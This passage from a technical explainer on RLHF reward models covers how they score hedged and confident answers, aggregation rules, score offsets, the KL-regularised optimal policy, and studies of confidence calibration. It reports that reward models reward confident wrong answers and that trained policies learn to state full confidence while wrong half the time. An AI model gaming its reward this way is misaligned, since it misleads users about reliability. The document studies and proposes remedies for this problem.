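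Suppose the questions are harder and annotators can seldom check the facts, so they prefer the correct response only 55% of the time. Correctness then adds only 0.20 to the score, and the correct response with a hedge scores 0.20 lower than the wrong response without one. The model predicts that annotators will prefer the hedged correct response 45% of the time. The table sets the score of the wrong response to zero.

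| Response | Score if correct responses win 70% | Score if correct responses win 55% |
|---|---|---|
| It's Nouakchott. | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| It's Nouadhibou. | 0 | 0 |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou. | −0.41 | −0.41 |

In both cases, the annotators dislike hedges equally and a majority prefers correct responses. The order changes because the preference for correctness becomes weaker than the preference against hedges. With a 60% preference against hedges, this happens whenever correct responses win less than 60% of the time.

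The model predicts that 45% of people would choose the hedged correct response over the wrong one, but best-of-n selection would always pick the wrong one if they were the only two candidates.

Adding the effects assumes that a hedge has the same effect whether the response is right or wrong, and whether the question is easy or hard. That is doubtful, because an annotator who has confirmed that an answer is correct may not care about a hedge. An alternative assumption is that annotators check some fraction of pairs, always choosing the correct response in those, and judge the rest by tone alone, picking at random if neither response contains a hedge. If they check 40% of pairs, a correct response beats a wrong one 70% of the time when neither is hedged, and 64% of the time when only the correct one is. If they check 10%, those figures are 55% and 46%. Adding the effects gave similar results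 for the hedged correct response, 61% and 45%, so the conclusion does not depend much on which assumption is used.

A real reward model doesn't have to add the effects of features like these. Its linear layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, but one number might represent hedging on a question with a well-known answer, and another hedging on a question nobody can answer. Whether training gives these two numbers different weights depends on the comparisons.

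### When annotators disagree

The example also pools all annotators, as if they were one person who sometimes changes their mind. If hedged responses lose 60% of the time, every annotator may mildly dislike hedges, or 60% of annotators may always reject them while 40% always prefer them. The weight for a hedge is −0.41 in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem for even splits, where indifferent annotators look the same as two opposed camps if each annotator makes only one comparison. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish these populations. In the hedge example, annotators with a mild dislike would choose the same way in both comparisons 52% of the time, while annotators in fixed camps would always do so.

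When people disagree, the reward model may not give the highest score to the response that most of them prefer. Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. In that case, training with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

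Suppose a language model gives three answers to a medical question: one blunt, one with a brief hedge, and one full of caveats. Sixty percent of annotators rank the blunt answer first, the brief hedge second, and the caveats last. The other 40% rank the brief hedge first, the caveats second, and the blunt answer last. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the briefly hedged one wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the one full of caveats.

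Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives the briefly hedged answer a score 0.31 higher than the blunt answer, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer the briefly hedged answer, when only 40% do. If the developer removes the answer full of caveats, the blunt answer scores higher than the briefly hedged one, even though people's preferences are the same. So the scores depend partly on which alternatives the language model happened to produce.

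Borda scores favour responses that few people strongly object to, which may be sensible for a chatbot with many users. Critics say the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Some developers avoid mixed labels by labeling each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the ranking rule, so that responses are ordered by how many head-to-head contests they win. The blunt medical answer would then come first. Majority labels also omit how close the vote was. If hedged responses lose by 60% to 40% on every pair, they will lose every time in the training data. The training loss then keeps falling as the penalty for a hedge grows, so the size of the penalty depends on when the developer stops training. HelpSteer2-Preference has a similar problem, because its filters left only comparisons in which the retained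 choices agreed.

When everyone prefers one response to another, a reward model can still give the preferred response the lower score. This never happens when the Bradley-Terry loss is used to fit a separate score for each response. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so a change that improves its predictions for many comparisons can worsen them for a few. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference when it is a linear layer on fixed hidden states, and report that later work extends the result to richer models.

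The hedge example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose 90% of comparisons involve questions with known answers, where hedged responses lose 60% of the time. The other 10% involve questions that nobody can answer, where every annotator prefers the hedged response. Overall, hedged responses win 46% of the time. A model with a single weight for hedges would set it to ln(46/54) = −0.16, so it would lower the score of a hedged response even on the unanswerable questions. To score hedges differently on the two kinds of question, the network needs hidden states that distinguish them and enough comparisons about unanswerable questions to learn a separate weight for hedges there.

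## Scoring one answer and reading the number

You can score an answer with a trained reward model in a few lines of code, but most of the obvious interpretations of the score are wrong.

### The scoring call

To score "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" as a response to "What is the capital of Mauritania?", a program takes five steps:

1. It joins the prompt and the response into one text in the reward model's chat format, which puts special markers around the user's turn and the assistant's turn.
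2. It splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.
3. It runs the network over all the tokens once (a forward pass). The network writes nothing, so one pass is enough however long the response is.
4. It takes the hidden state at the last real token, usually a marker for the end of the response.
5. It applies the linear layer to that hidden state. Suppose the result is −0.4.

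The same text gets the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, but formatting mistakes can change the score without causing an error. For example, Lambert's code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens in each row, which works only if the padding comes after the text. If the software pads on the left, the code reads an earlier token or padding instead. Scoring a few responses alone and then in a batch exposes this mistake, because the two sets of scores should match. Cutting a long response at a length limit is also risky because it removes the end marker, so the linear layer reads a position that it isn't trained to score in ordinary training.

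### Why −0.4 is neither good nor bad

Training uses only score differences, so a reward model that added 10 to its score for every answer to a question about Mauritania would fit the comparisons equally well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same for rankings of any length, so collecting rankings instead of pairs doesn't help.

Zero is therefore not a pass mark. Putting a score of −0.4 through the logistic function gives σ(−0.4) = 0.40, which is the predicted chance that the answer would be preferred to a response scoring exactly zero, not the chance that the answer is good. There may be no response that scores exactly zero.

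The same problem affects scores for different prompts. The network produces some offset for each prompt, but no comparison corrected it. If the hedged answer scores −0.4 and a letter of condolence scores 2.0, the letter isn't necessarily the better response. A developer who filters training data with one threshold for all prompts may throw away every answer to one question and keep every answer to another. Keeping the few highest-scoring responses to each prompt avoids this.

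Average scores over many prompts can be compared safely when both averages use the same prompts, because the offsets add the same amount to each. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tracked RLHF runs this way, scoring each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts every ten steps.

Developers could also determine the offsets during training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, and these comparisons linked all the prompts together, only one constant, shared by all prompts, would remain undetermined. The paper argues that such pairs would also be easier to label reliably, because the two responses differ more in quality on average. It is less clear what an annotator's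 preference would mean when one response correctly names a capital city and the other is a kind letter.

Two reward models can differ in their gaps as well as their offsets. Longer training and majority labels tend to widen the gaps. A gap of 2.0 in one model may correspond to a gap of 0.5 in another.

### Comparing the answer with other answers

A single score becomes useful when compared with other scores for the same prompt. The developer collects other responses, scores them with the same reward model, and reports where the answer ranks. The logistic function converts the difference between the answer's score and each other response's score into a predicted win probability. The table shows these results for the hedged answer, using invented scores.

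| Response | Score | Chance that the hedged correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| It's Nouakchott. | 1.2 | 17% |
| I'm certain it's Nouakchott. | 0.6 | 27% |
| It's Nouadhibou. | 0.1 | 38% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | −0.4 | |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou. | −1.3 | 71% |
| It's a city on the coast. | −1.8 | 80% |

The hedged correct answer comes fourth of six, with an average win probability of 47%. The third row is the most worrying because this reward model predicts that 62% of people would prefer the answer that names the wrong city. Adding 5 to every score would change the −0.4 to 4.6 but leave the rank and all the percentages unchanged.

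The rank depends on which responses the developer collects. If the set includes a few garbled ones, almost any answer ranks high. Responses sampled from the policy show how the answer compares with what users would otherwise get. Fein and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt in their best-of-n tests. With that many independent samples, an answer's percentile has a standard error of about 6 points near the middle of the range, which is good enough for most purposes. Variants written by hand, like those in the table, are better for measuring how a particular change of wording affects the score.

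The percentages need a separate check. The older reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain statements 5.89 higher than hedges on average. Taken literally, that gap means 99.7% of people would choose the plain statement, which is hard to believe. A developer can test the percentages by taking held-out comparisons with a gap of about 1.6, where the model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 83% of the time, and counting how often they did. If they chose it only 70% of the time, the gaps are too wide, and dividing them by about 1.9 would correct this group without changing the ranks.

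### Centering and normalization

Many methods fix the free constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all item scores to sum to zero. The six scores in the table have a mean of −0.27, so centering them moves the hedged answer from −0.4 to −0.13. The negative sign now means only that the answer scores below the average of this set.

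*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work centered scores at zero for each prompt to reduce the variance of the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. If that mean is taken over all prompts, subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount, so scores for different prompts are no more comparable than before.

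Dividing by the standard deviation changes the gaps between scores. If it halves them, the plain statement's lead over the hedged answer falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and its predicted win probability falls from 83% to 69%. Dividing separately for each prompt can be worse. When all the responses to a prompt are nearly identical, their scores differ mostly by noise, and the division gives that noise the same spread as real differences between responses to other prompts.

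### Scores before the last token

The linear layer can turn any token's hidden state into a number, so a program can plot a score after every word. In an ordinary reward model, the scores before the last token mean very little. Nikulkov trained seven such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compared the scores halfway through the two responses in each test pair. The better response scored higher only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token.

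Such plots can still look convincing because the changes from token to token always add up to the final score. Each change is the difference between two neighbouring scores, so the changes would add up even if every score before the last were noise.

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the training loss, one for the distance between each token's score and the final score, and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. Together they train the score at each token to predict the average final score of responses that begin the same way. Accuracy halfway through a response rose to between 58% and 89%, with the best results in the largest models, while accuracy at the last token changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

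In one of Nikulkov's examples, the prompt asks for the capital of Italy. When the response is "It is Rome", the score drops during the first two words, jumps at "Rome", and ends below the score for "Rome" alone. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" might produce a similar drop, but this would be a drop in a forecast of how the response will turn out. Annotators may have disliked the hedge itself, or responses that opened with it may often have gone on to give a wrong answer. The forecast also assumes that the rest of the response resembles the training data, whereas a different policy might finish the same opening much better.

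Even with the new method, the scores are only approximate forecasts. Nikulkov found that the errors shrank as the response went on but remained correlated with the score, which should not happen if the model used all the information in the text. The score often jumped sharply at the end marker, because until it appears the response can still add something right or wrong. To measure how much a hedge lowers the score, it is better to score the finished response with and without it.

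### What training does with the score

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy π usually maximizes its score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the policy and the starting model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

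This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes:

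β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the products and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. So the free constant that makes a lone score meaningless doesn't change the best policy either.

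Suppose the starting model hedges in 40% of its answers to a question, and every hedged answer scores 1.0 less than every unhedged one. The odds of a hedge start at 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the solution multiplies them by exp(−1.0/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Hedged share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | | 40% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.003% |

A gap of 1.0 means the reward model predicts that 27% of people would choose the hedged answer. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that answer to about one user in 33,000. This would happen even if the reward model predicted people's preferences perfectly, because the objective rewards the policy for giving the more popular answer almost every time.

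The hedged share never reaches exactly zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the best policy under this penalty can produce exactly the responses that the starting model could. This also means that if the starting model never hedges, no reward for hedging will make the best policy hedge.

The scale of the scores also matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) explains. With the penalty, however, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. The hedge then lowers the score by 2.0, and at β = 0.5 the hedged share falls to 1.2% instead of 8%. If a reward model's score gaps are too wide, training will remove hedges faster than people's preferences justify, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

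The solution can also be used in reverse, to infer a difference in score from a change in probabilities. If the hedged share fell from 40% to 8.3% at β = 0.5, the odds fell by a factor of e², which implies that a hedge lowered the score by 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues use this relation to train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The trained policy's probabilities then imply a score for any response. These implied scores seem to be less accurate, since models that Nikulkov trained with this kind of objective ranked 78% to 84% of complete pairs correctly.

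### Why real training falls short of the formula

The formula assumes that the policy can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) states this assumption in its derivation as "a general non-parametric policy class". A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training that removes hedges from answers about capital cities, where they are rarely useful, may also remove them from answers about drug interactions.

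No one can compute Z(x), because that would mean scoring every possible response. The training algorithm works from a limited number of sampled responses instead. Once hedges become rare, it hardly ever samples one, so it gets little information about the prompts where a hedge would have scored well.

Training also stops long before the policy reaches the formula's solution. Nikulkov set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and trained for one pass through the prompts. With that weight, the formula would multiply the odds of a hedge by e^−1000, which is practically zero, for a gap of 1.0. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves, probably much more than such a weak penalty does.

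Nikulkov's runs also show how much the outcome depends on the training procedure. The algorithm uses a second network, the value model, to predict a response's final score before the response is complete. In one run, the value model was a frozen copy of the reward model. The resulting policy's divergence from the starting model was 26% lower than with the standard procedure, although a separate reward model gave the two policies similar scores. Those two runs used different reward models for training, but the divergence was also lower than in runs that used the same reward model and updated the value model. If training had reached the exact solution, runs with the same reward model and the same β would have produced the same policy.

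So the table of hedged shares indicates the direction and rough strength of the pressure, but not how often a particular chatbot will hedge.

### Best-of-n uses only the order

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring sample, however small its lead. In the same example, the program returns a hedged answer only if all n samples contain a hedge, which happens with probability 0.4ⁿ regardless of the size of the penalty.

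| Method | Hedged share if a hedge costs 1.0 | Hedged share if a hedge costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% |
| Exact solution, β = 0.5 | 8% | 40% |
| Exact solution, β = 0.1 | 0.003% | 38% |
| Best of 4 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Best of 8 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

A penalty of 0.01 means that people are almost evenly split, and it has little effect on training with either value of β. Best of 8 still nearly eliminates hedged answers. The example exaggerates this effect, because real answers also differ in content, length and tone. When those differences change the score by a point or more, a penalty of 0.01 only decides near-ties. But near-ties are common on short factual questions, where many samples differ mainly in wording.

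A developer who plans to use best-of-n can also train the policy for it by rewarding the highest score among k samples instead of the average score. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that this has the same best policy as ordinary training with a reshaped score. The reshaping multiplies small gaps in score by k × F^(k−1), where F is the share of the trained policy's own responses that score no higher. With k = 4, gaps near the 90th percentile become almost three times as large, and gaps near the median become half as large. If the hedged answers lie in the bottom half, this training therefore discourages them less than ordinary training with the same β.

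## Testing what a hedge does to the score of a correct answer

A developer can test what a hedge costs by scoring the same answer with and without it. Doing this for a correct and a wrong answer gives four responses to each question. Fein and colleagues propose an ideal order for their scores:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

"It's Nouakchott" should score highest, followed by "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", because the hedge makes the reader doubt a correct answer. The wrong answer, "It's Nouadhibou", should score lowest, below "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou", which at least warns the reader to check. Fein and colleagues expect this order only from a reward model with some ability at the task. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has no way to produce it.

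A fixed penalty for hedging can't produce the ideal order either. In the invented example where each hedge lowered the score by 0.41, the hedged wrong answer always came last. For the ideal order, a hedge has to lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

One weakness of the test is that a hedge also makes the response longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words to a response that may have only four. When Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to math problems to more than twice their length, four of their five reward models scored them above wrong solutions less often. A developer can check for this by also scoring the answer with a neutral seven-word opening, such as "Here is what you asked me for", and separately with a strengthener of similar length. If all three versions lose about the same amount, the drop comes from the extra words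 rather than the doubt.

### Results for five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran the hedge test on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model, which is built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of network. The Skywork models share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

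The questions came from four datasets. GSM8K-MC has grade-school math problems, and MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects. The team also used 18 multiple-choice tasks from BigBench and factual questions from PlausibleQA, keeping the three most plausible wrong answers to each PlausibleQA question. The plain response was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged response replaced those words with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

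The table averages the four datasets. The drop is in percentage points, and adding it to the hedged figure gives the plain figure.

| Reward model | Plain correct scores above plain wrong | Hedged correct scores above plain wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 |
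| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 |

One short hedge lowered the accuracy of the three large reward models from fairly reliable to roughly chance. The DeBERTa model's accuracy dropped only a little, but that doesn't show it handles hedges better, because its accuracy was already near chance when neither answer had a hedge.

The results behind the averages differ widely between datasets. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5% of cases on GSM8K-MC, compared with 66.8% on PlausibleQA. A likely reason is that the math responses contain only a final number, so the reward model would have to solve the problem itself to distinguish a right number from a wrong one. If it can't, the order depends on the hedge, as in the invented example with harder questions.

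The reward models did worst on the last step of the ideal order, scoring a hedged wrong answer above a plain one. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B did this only 0.7% of the time. Fein and colleagues write that all their models significantly prefer plain wrong answers, but in their detailed results, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. It also scored hedged correct answers above plain wrong ones 77.7% of the time. With 738 questions, these rates are too far from 50% to be chance. The same model favored the hedged wrong answer only 5.6% of the time on GSM8K-MC, so it had not learned a general rule about doubt. Still, a reward model can evidently come close to the ideal order on some kinds of question.

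All these figures come from one hedge, always in the same place, on short answers that are either right or wrong. "Probably" might lower the score much less than "I'm not entirely sure". In a long response, a hedge usually applies to one claim among many, such as a patient's recovery time but not the diagnosis, and it may come with a reason. The test covers none of these cases, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. To learn how a reward model treats a particular policy's hedges, a developer can collect hedged responses from that policy and score them with and without the hedges.

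### Stating confidence as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a test in which length hardly varies. They added an instruction to each prompt in RewardBench's comparisons, asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. Then they appended a line such as "Confidence: 2" or "Confidence: 9" to the responses, drawing low ratings at random from 0 to 3 and high ones from 7 to 10.

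They ran the test in four modes. In the first, they left the original comparisons unchanged. In the second, they scored each chosen response twice, once with a high rating and once with a low one, and in the third they did the same with each rejected response. In the fourth, they gave the chosen response a low rating and the rejected response a high one.

The table gives results for two ordinary reward models, ArmoRM and one from the OpenRLHF project. It also includes Tulu-2-DPO, a policy trained with direct preference optimization, whose score is derived from the probabilities it assigns.

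| Model | Original: chosen scores higher | Chosen response: high rating scores higher | Rejected response: high rating scores higher | Ratings reversed: chosen scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 41% |
| OpenRLHF | 83% | 97% | 94% | 48% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 64% |

Developers would mostly want confident chosen responses to score high, since a good response should be confident. The problem is that the two ordinary reward models favored high confidence nearly as often in rejected responses. Reversing the confidence ratings lowered ArmoRM's ranking accuracy from 92% to 41%, so a single digit at the end often affected the score more than all the text before it.

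Some rejected responses in RewardBench are accurate but less helpful or less safe, so high confidence in their accuracy could be reasonable. The choice of number may also affect the score. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favored particular ratings, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in a similar test.

For each question in that test, they checked whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first, and which of the three words gave the correct answer its highest score. Ideally, "high" would score best when the model ranked the correct answer first, and "low" when it didn't. The correlation between correct ranking and the confidence level of the best-scoring word was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and close to zero for the other two. So the better reward models' scores do link stated confidence slightly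 to correctness, which the numerical ratings alone would not have shown.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

If reward models favor confident responses, training against them should make a policy state more confidence. Leng and colleagues first looked for this effect in published models. They compared two language models with versions further trained on human preferences, asking all four to rate their confidence after each answer to a set of commonsense questions. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before this training and were mostly near the top after it.

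One of the pairs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. The other used direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. Confidence rose there too, so the comparisons themselves are probably part of the cause.

The team's training runs give a cleaner test, although their paper doesn't present them this way. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO twice, both times with an ordinary reward model. In the first run, none of the prompts asked for a confidence rating. In the second, they added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model scored responses that included a rating.

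The published results report each policy's accuracy and expected calibration error, and the average stated confidence can't exceed the sum of the two. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On the commonsense questions, answered without reasoning, the upper limit on average confidence was 93% before training, 94% after the first run and 99.7% after the second. On a test of counting objects, accuracy after the second run was 50.3% and the calibration error was 0.497. These add up to exactly 1, which means that the policy stated full confidence in every answer while getting half of them wrong.

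So ordinary PPO changed stated confidence very little in this case, but the ratings rose to the top of the scale when the reward model had ratings to score. The effect was weaker in the other language model, Mistral-7B. The team trained it with one fifth the learning rate and five times the penalty for diverging from the starting model, so one would expect a smaller change.

### Retraining the reward model: PPO-M

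Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, trains an existing reward model further before PPO begins. Each comparison becomes four responses, because the chosen and the rejected response each appear once with a high rating and once with a low one. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term favors a higher score when a good response expresses confidence, and the second favors a higher score when a bad response expresses doubt. Nobody has to label the responses as right or wrong, because the original choices are used instead.

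With a fixed preference for confidence, a high rating adds the same amount, k, to every score. The loss is then −log σ(k) − log σ(−k), which has its minimum of 1.39 at k = 0 and rises to 2.25 at k = 2. Training therefore pushes a fixed bonus toward zero. The loss can fall below 1.39 only if the effect of a rating comes to depend on the response it follows, which the ideal order for hedges also requires.

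The team took about 2,500 comparisons from each of 12 public datasets. Where the annotations allowed, they kept only comparisons with a large difference in quality. This filter matters in mathematics because two solutions of similar quality often reach the same answer by different methods. On such pairs, the second term would teach the reward model to score a correct solution lower for being confident.

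Applying PPO-M to the OpenRLHF reward model from the table above reduced the share of rejected responses that scored higher with a high rating from 94% to 38%. For chosen responses, the share fell too far, from 97% to 64%, but the effect of a rating now clearly depended on the response. With the ratings reversed, ranking accuracy rose from 48% to 69%. Accuracy on the original comparisons stayed about the same, at 82%.

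### Adjusting the score: PPO-C

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and changes the reward during training. A program removes the stated confidence from the response and scores what is left, so the reward model never sees the rating. It then adjusts this score r̂ according to the confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Δ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch, it becomes 0.1 times the batch's average score plus 0.9 times its previous value. The team set w to 2. If a response states no confidence, s is 0.5, so the score stays the same.

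Suppose the running average is 2.0 and a response scores 1.0 without its rating. If it stated a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 1.0 + 2 × (−1.0) × 0.4 = 0.2. If it stated 0.2, the reward is 1.0 + 2 × (−1.0) × (−0.3) = 1.6. For a response that scores above the average, confidence has the opposite effect:

| Score without the rating | Reward at confidence 0.2 | Reward at 0.5 | Reward at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
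| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

With w = 2, the formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ). Higher stated confidence then raises the reward for a response that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. At zero confidence, any response receives the average reward, and at full confidence, the response's distance above or below the average doubles.

This causes two problems. First, the reward is linear in s, so the best rating is 10 if a response is likely to score above average and 0 if not. A policy that fully maximized this reward would never state 7, even when it was right 70% of the time. In practice, training stops well before that point. Second, Δ averages over many prompts, but scores for different prompts have different offsets. A correct answer to a prompt whose scores are all low would count as below average, and the policy would get more reward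 for doubting it.

Both remedies also rely on a stand-in for correctness. PPO-M uses the annotators' choices, so if they chose a fluent wrong answer, it trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated confidently. PPO-C uses the reward model's own score, and it increases the reward for confidence in a wrong answer if that score is high.

### What the remedies achieved

Leng and colleagues tested the trained policies on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the Llama model's results on the commonsense questions without reasoning. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

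| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, prompts ask for ratings | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

PPO-C cut calibration error to about a quarter of ordinary PPO's without reducing accuracy. Its calibration error was lower than ordinary PPO's in all 24 combinations of two language models, six datasets and two ways of answering, and PPO-M's was lower in 23. The models' general chat ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the Llama model scored 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

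But ratings with a low calibration error can still be useless for spotting wrong answers. A policy that is right 77% of the time and rates every answer 7.7 has no calibration error, but its ratings don't help a reader decide which answers to check. In the table, the AUC for PPO-C is about the same as it was before any of this training. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M raised the AUC in 13 of the 24 cases and PPO-C in 16, which is more mixed than the team's claim that both methods consistently raise it. The remedies seem mostly to have lowered the policies' ratings for right and wrong answers alike.

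One variant did better. The team added the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimization and trained a Mistral policy on the result. Its AUC was higher than the original policy's in all 12 cases. On math problems with reasoning it rose from 0.53 to 0.72, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19. A single language model is thin evidence, but it suggests that a policy can learn to doubt the right answers to the right degree when the training teaches this directly. (The original comparisons stay in the loss, which the team says keeps the policy from forgetting what it had learned.)

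### Does a hedge deserve a penalty?

A reward model should give a correct answer a lower score for a needless hedge, because the hedge makes the answer worse. People ask a chatbot for the capital of Mauritania because they want to know it, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" sends them off to look it up somewhere else. The ideal order already puts the plain correct answer first.

But the objection only covers hedges on answers that turn out to be right. Suppose a needless hedge causes the reader 1 unit of trouble, and a hedge on a wrong answer spares them 5. If an answer has probability q of being right, the hedge helps on average when 5 × (1 − q) > q, which means q is below about 83%. In a pub quiz, a hedge on a wrong answer might spare the reader no more trouble than a needless one causes, so hedging would make sense only below 50%. For a drug dose, it might make sense even at 98%.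 Whether a hedge deserves a penalty therefore depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

A penalty that ignores correctness can't follow this rule. To test whether real penalties ignore it, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one when neither had a hedge. Under the rule, a hedge on the correct answer should lower its score in the first group and raise it in the second, where the reward model scored a different answer higher. The table shows how often the plain correct answer scored above the hedged correct answer in each group.

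| Dataset | Skywork-Llama-8B, ranking right | Skywork-Llama-8B, ranking wrong | AllenAI-Llama-8B, ranking right | AllenAI-Llama-8B, ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| MMLU | 99.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 82.3% |
| BigBench | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.4% | 90.5% |
| PlausibleQA | 98.8% | 87.2% | 84.6% | 23.5% |

Skywork-Llama-8B penalized the hedge almost every time in both groups. AllenAI-Llama-8B did much the same on three datasets, but on PlausibleQA it usually scored the hedged version higher when its own ranking was wrong, as the ideal order requires. These percentages measure how often a penalty occurred, not its size, so they could miss a smaller penalty on doubtful answers. Even so, a penalty that appears in 100% of both groups isn't a response to the hedge being needless.

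A better defense of the reward models is that they may just be predicting the choices of annotators who preferred confident answers because they couldn't check the facts. In that case, the ideal order is a standard for the whole process, including the instructions to annotators, and a developer who only retrains the reward model on more choices made the same way should expect the same penalty. Even if this explains the penalty, it is still harmful because the user still gets the confident wrong answer.

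The penalty could also be harmless if a policy hedges more or less at random, because the reader loses no information when those hedges are removed. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used 13 models and 11 datasets to test whether hedges track how sure a language model is. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence.

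A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated as the share of further sampled responses to the same question that didn't contradict it, as judged by another language model. If a model answers "Nouakchott" in nine of ten samples and "Nouadhibou" in the other, its confidence in Nouakchott is 0.9. Averaging over every sentence that contains "I think" gives the confidence that goes with that phrase for that model and dataset. This approach doesn't assume that the model uses such phrases as people do. If "perhaps" always went with a confidence of 0.9, a reader could learn to interpret it that way.

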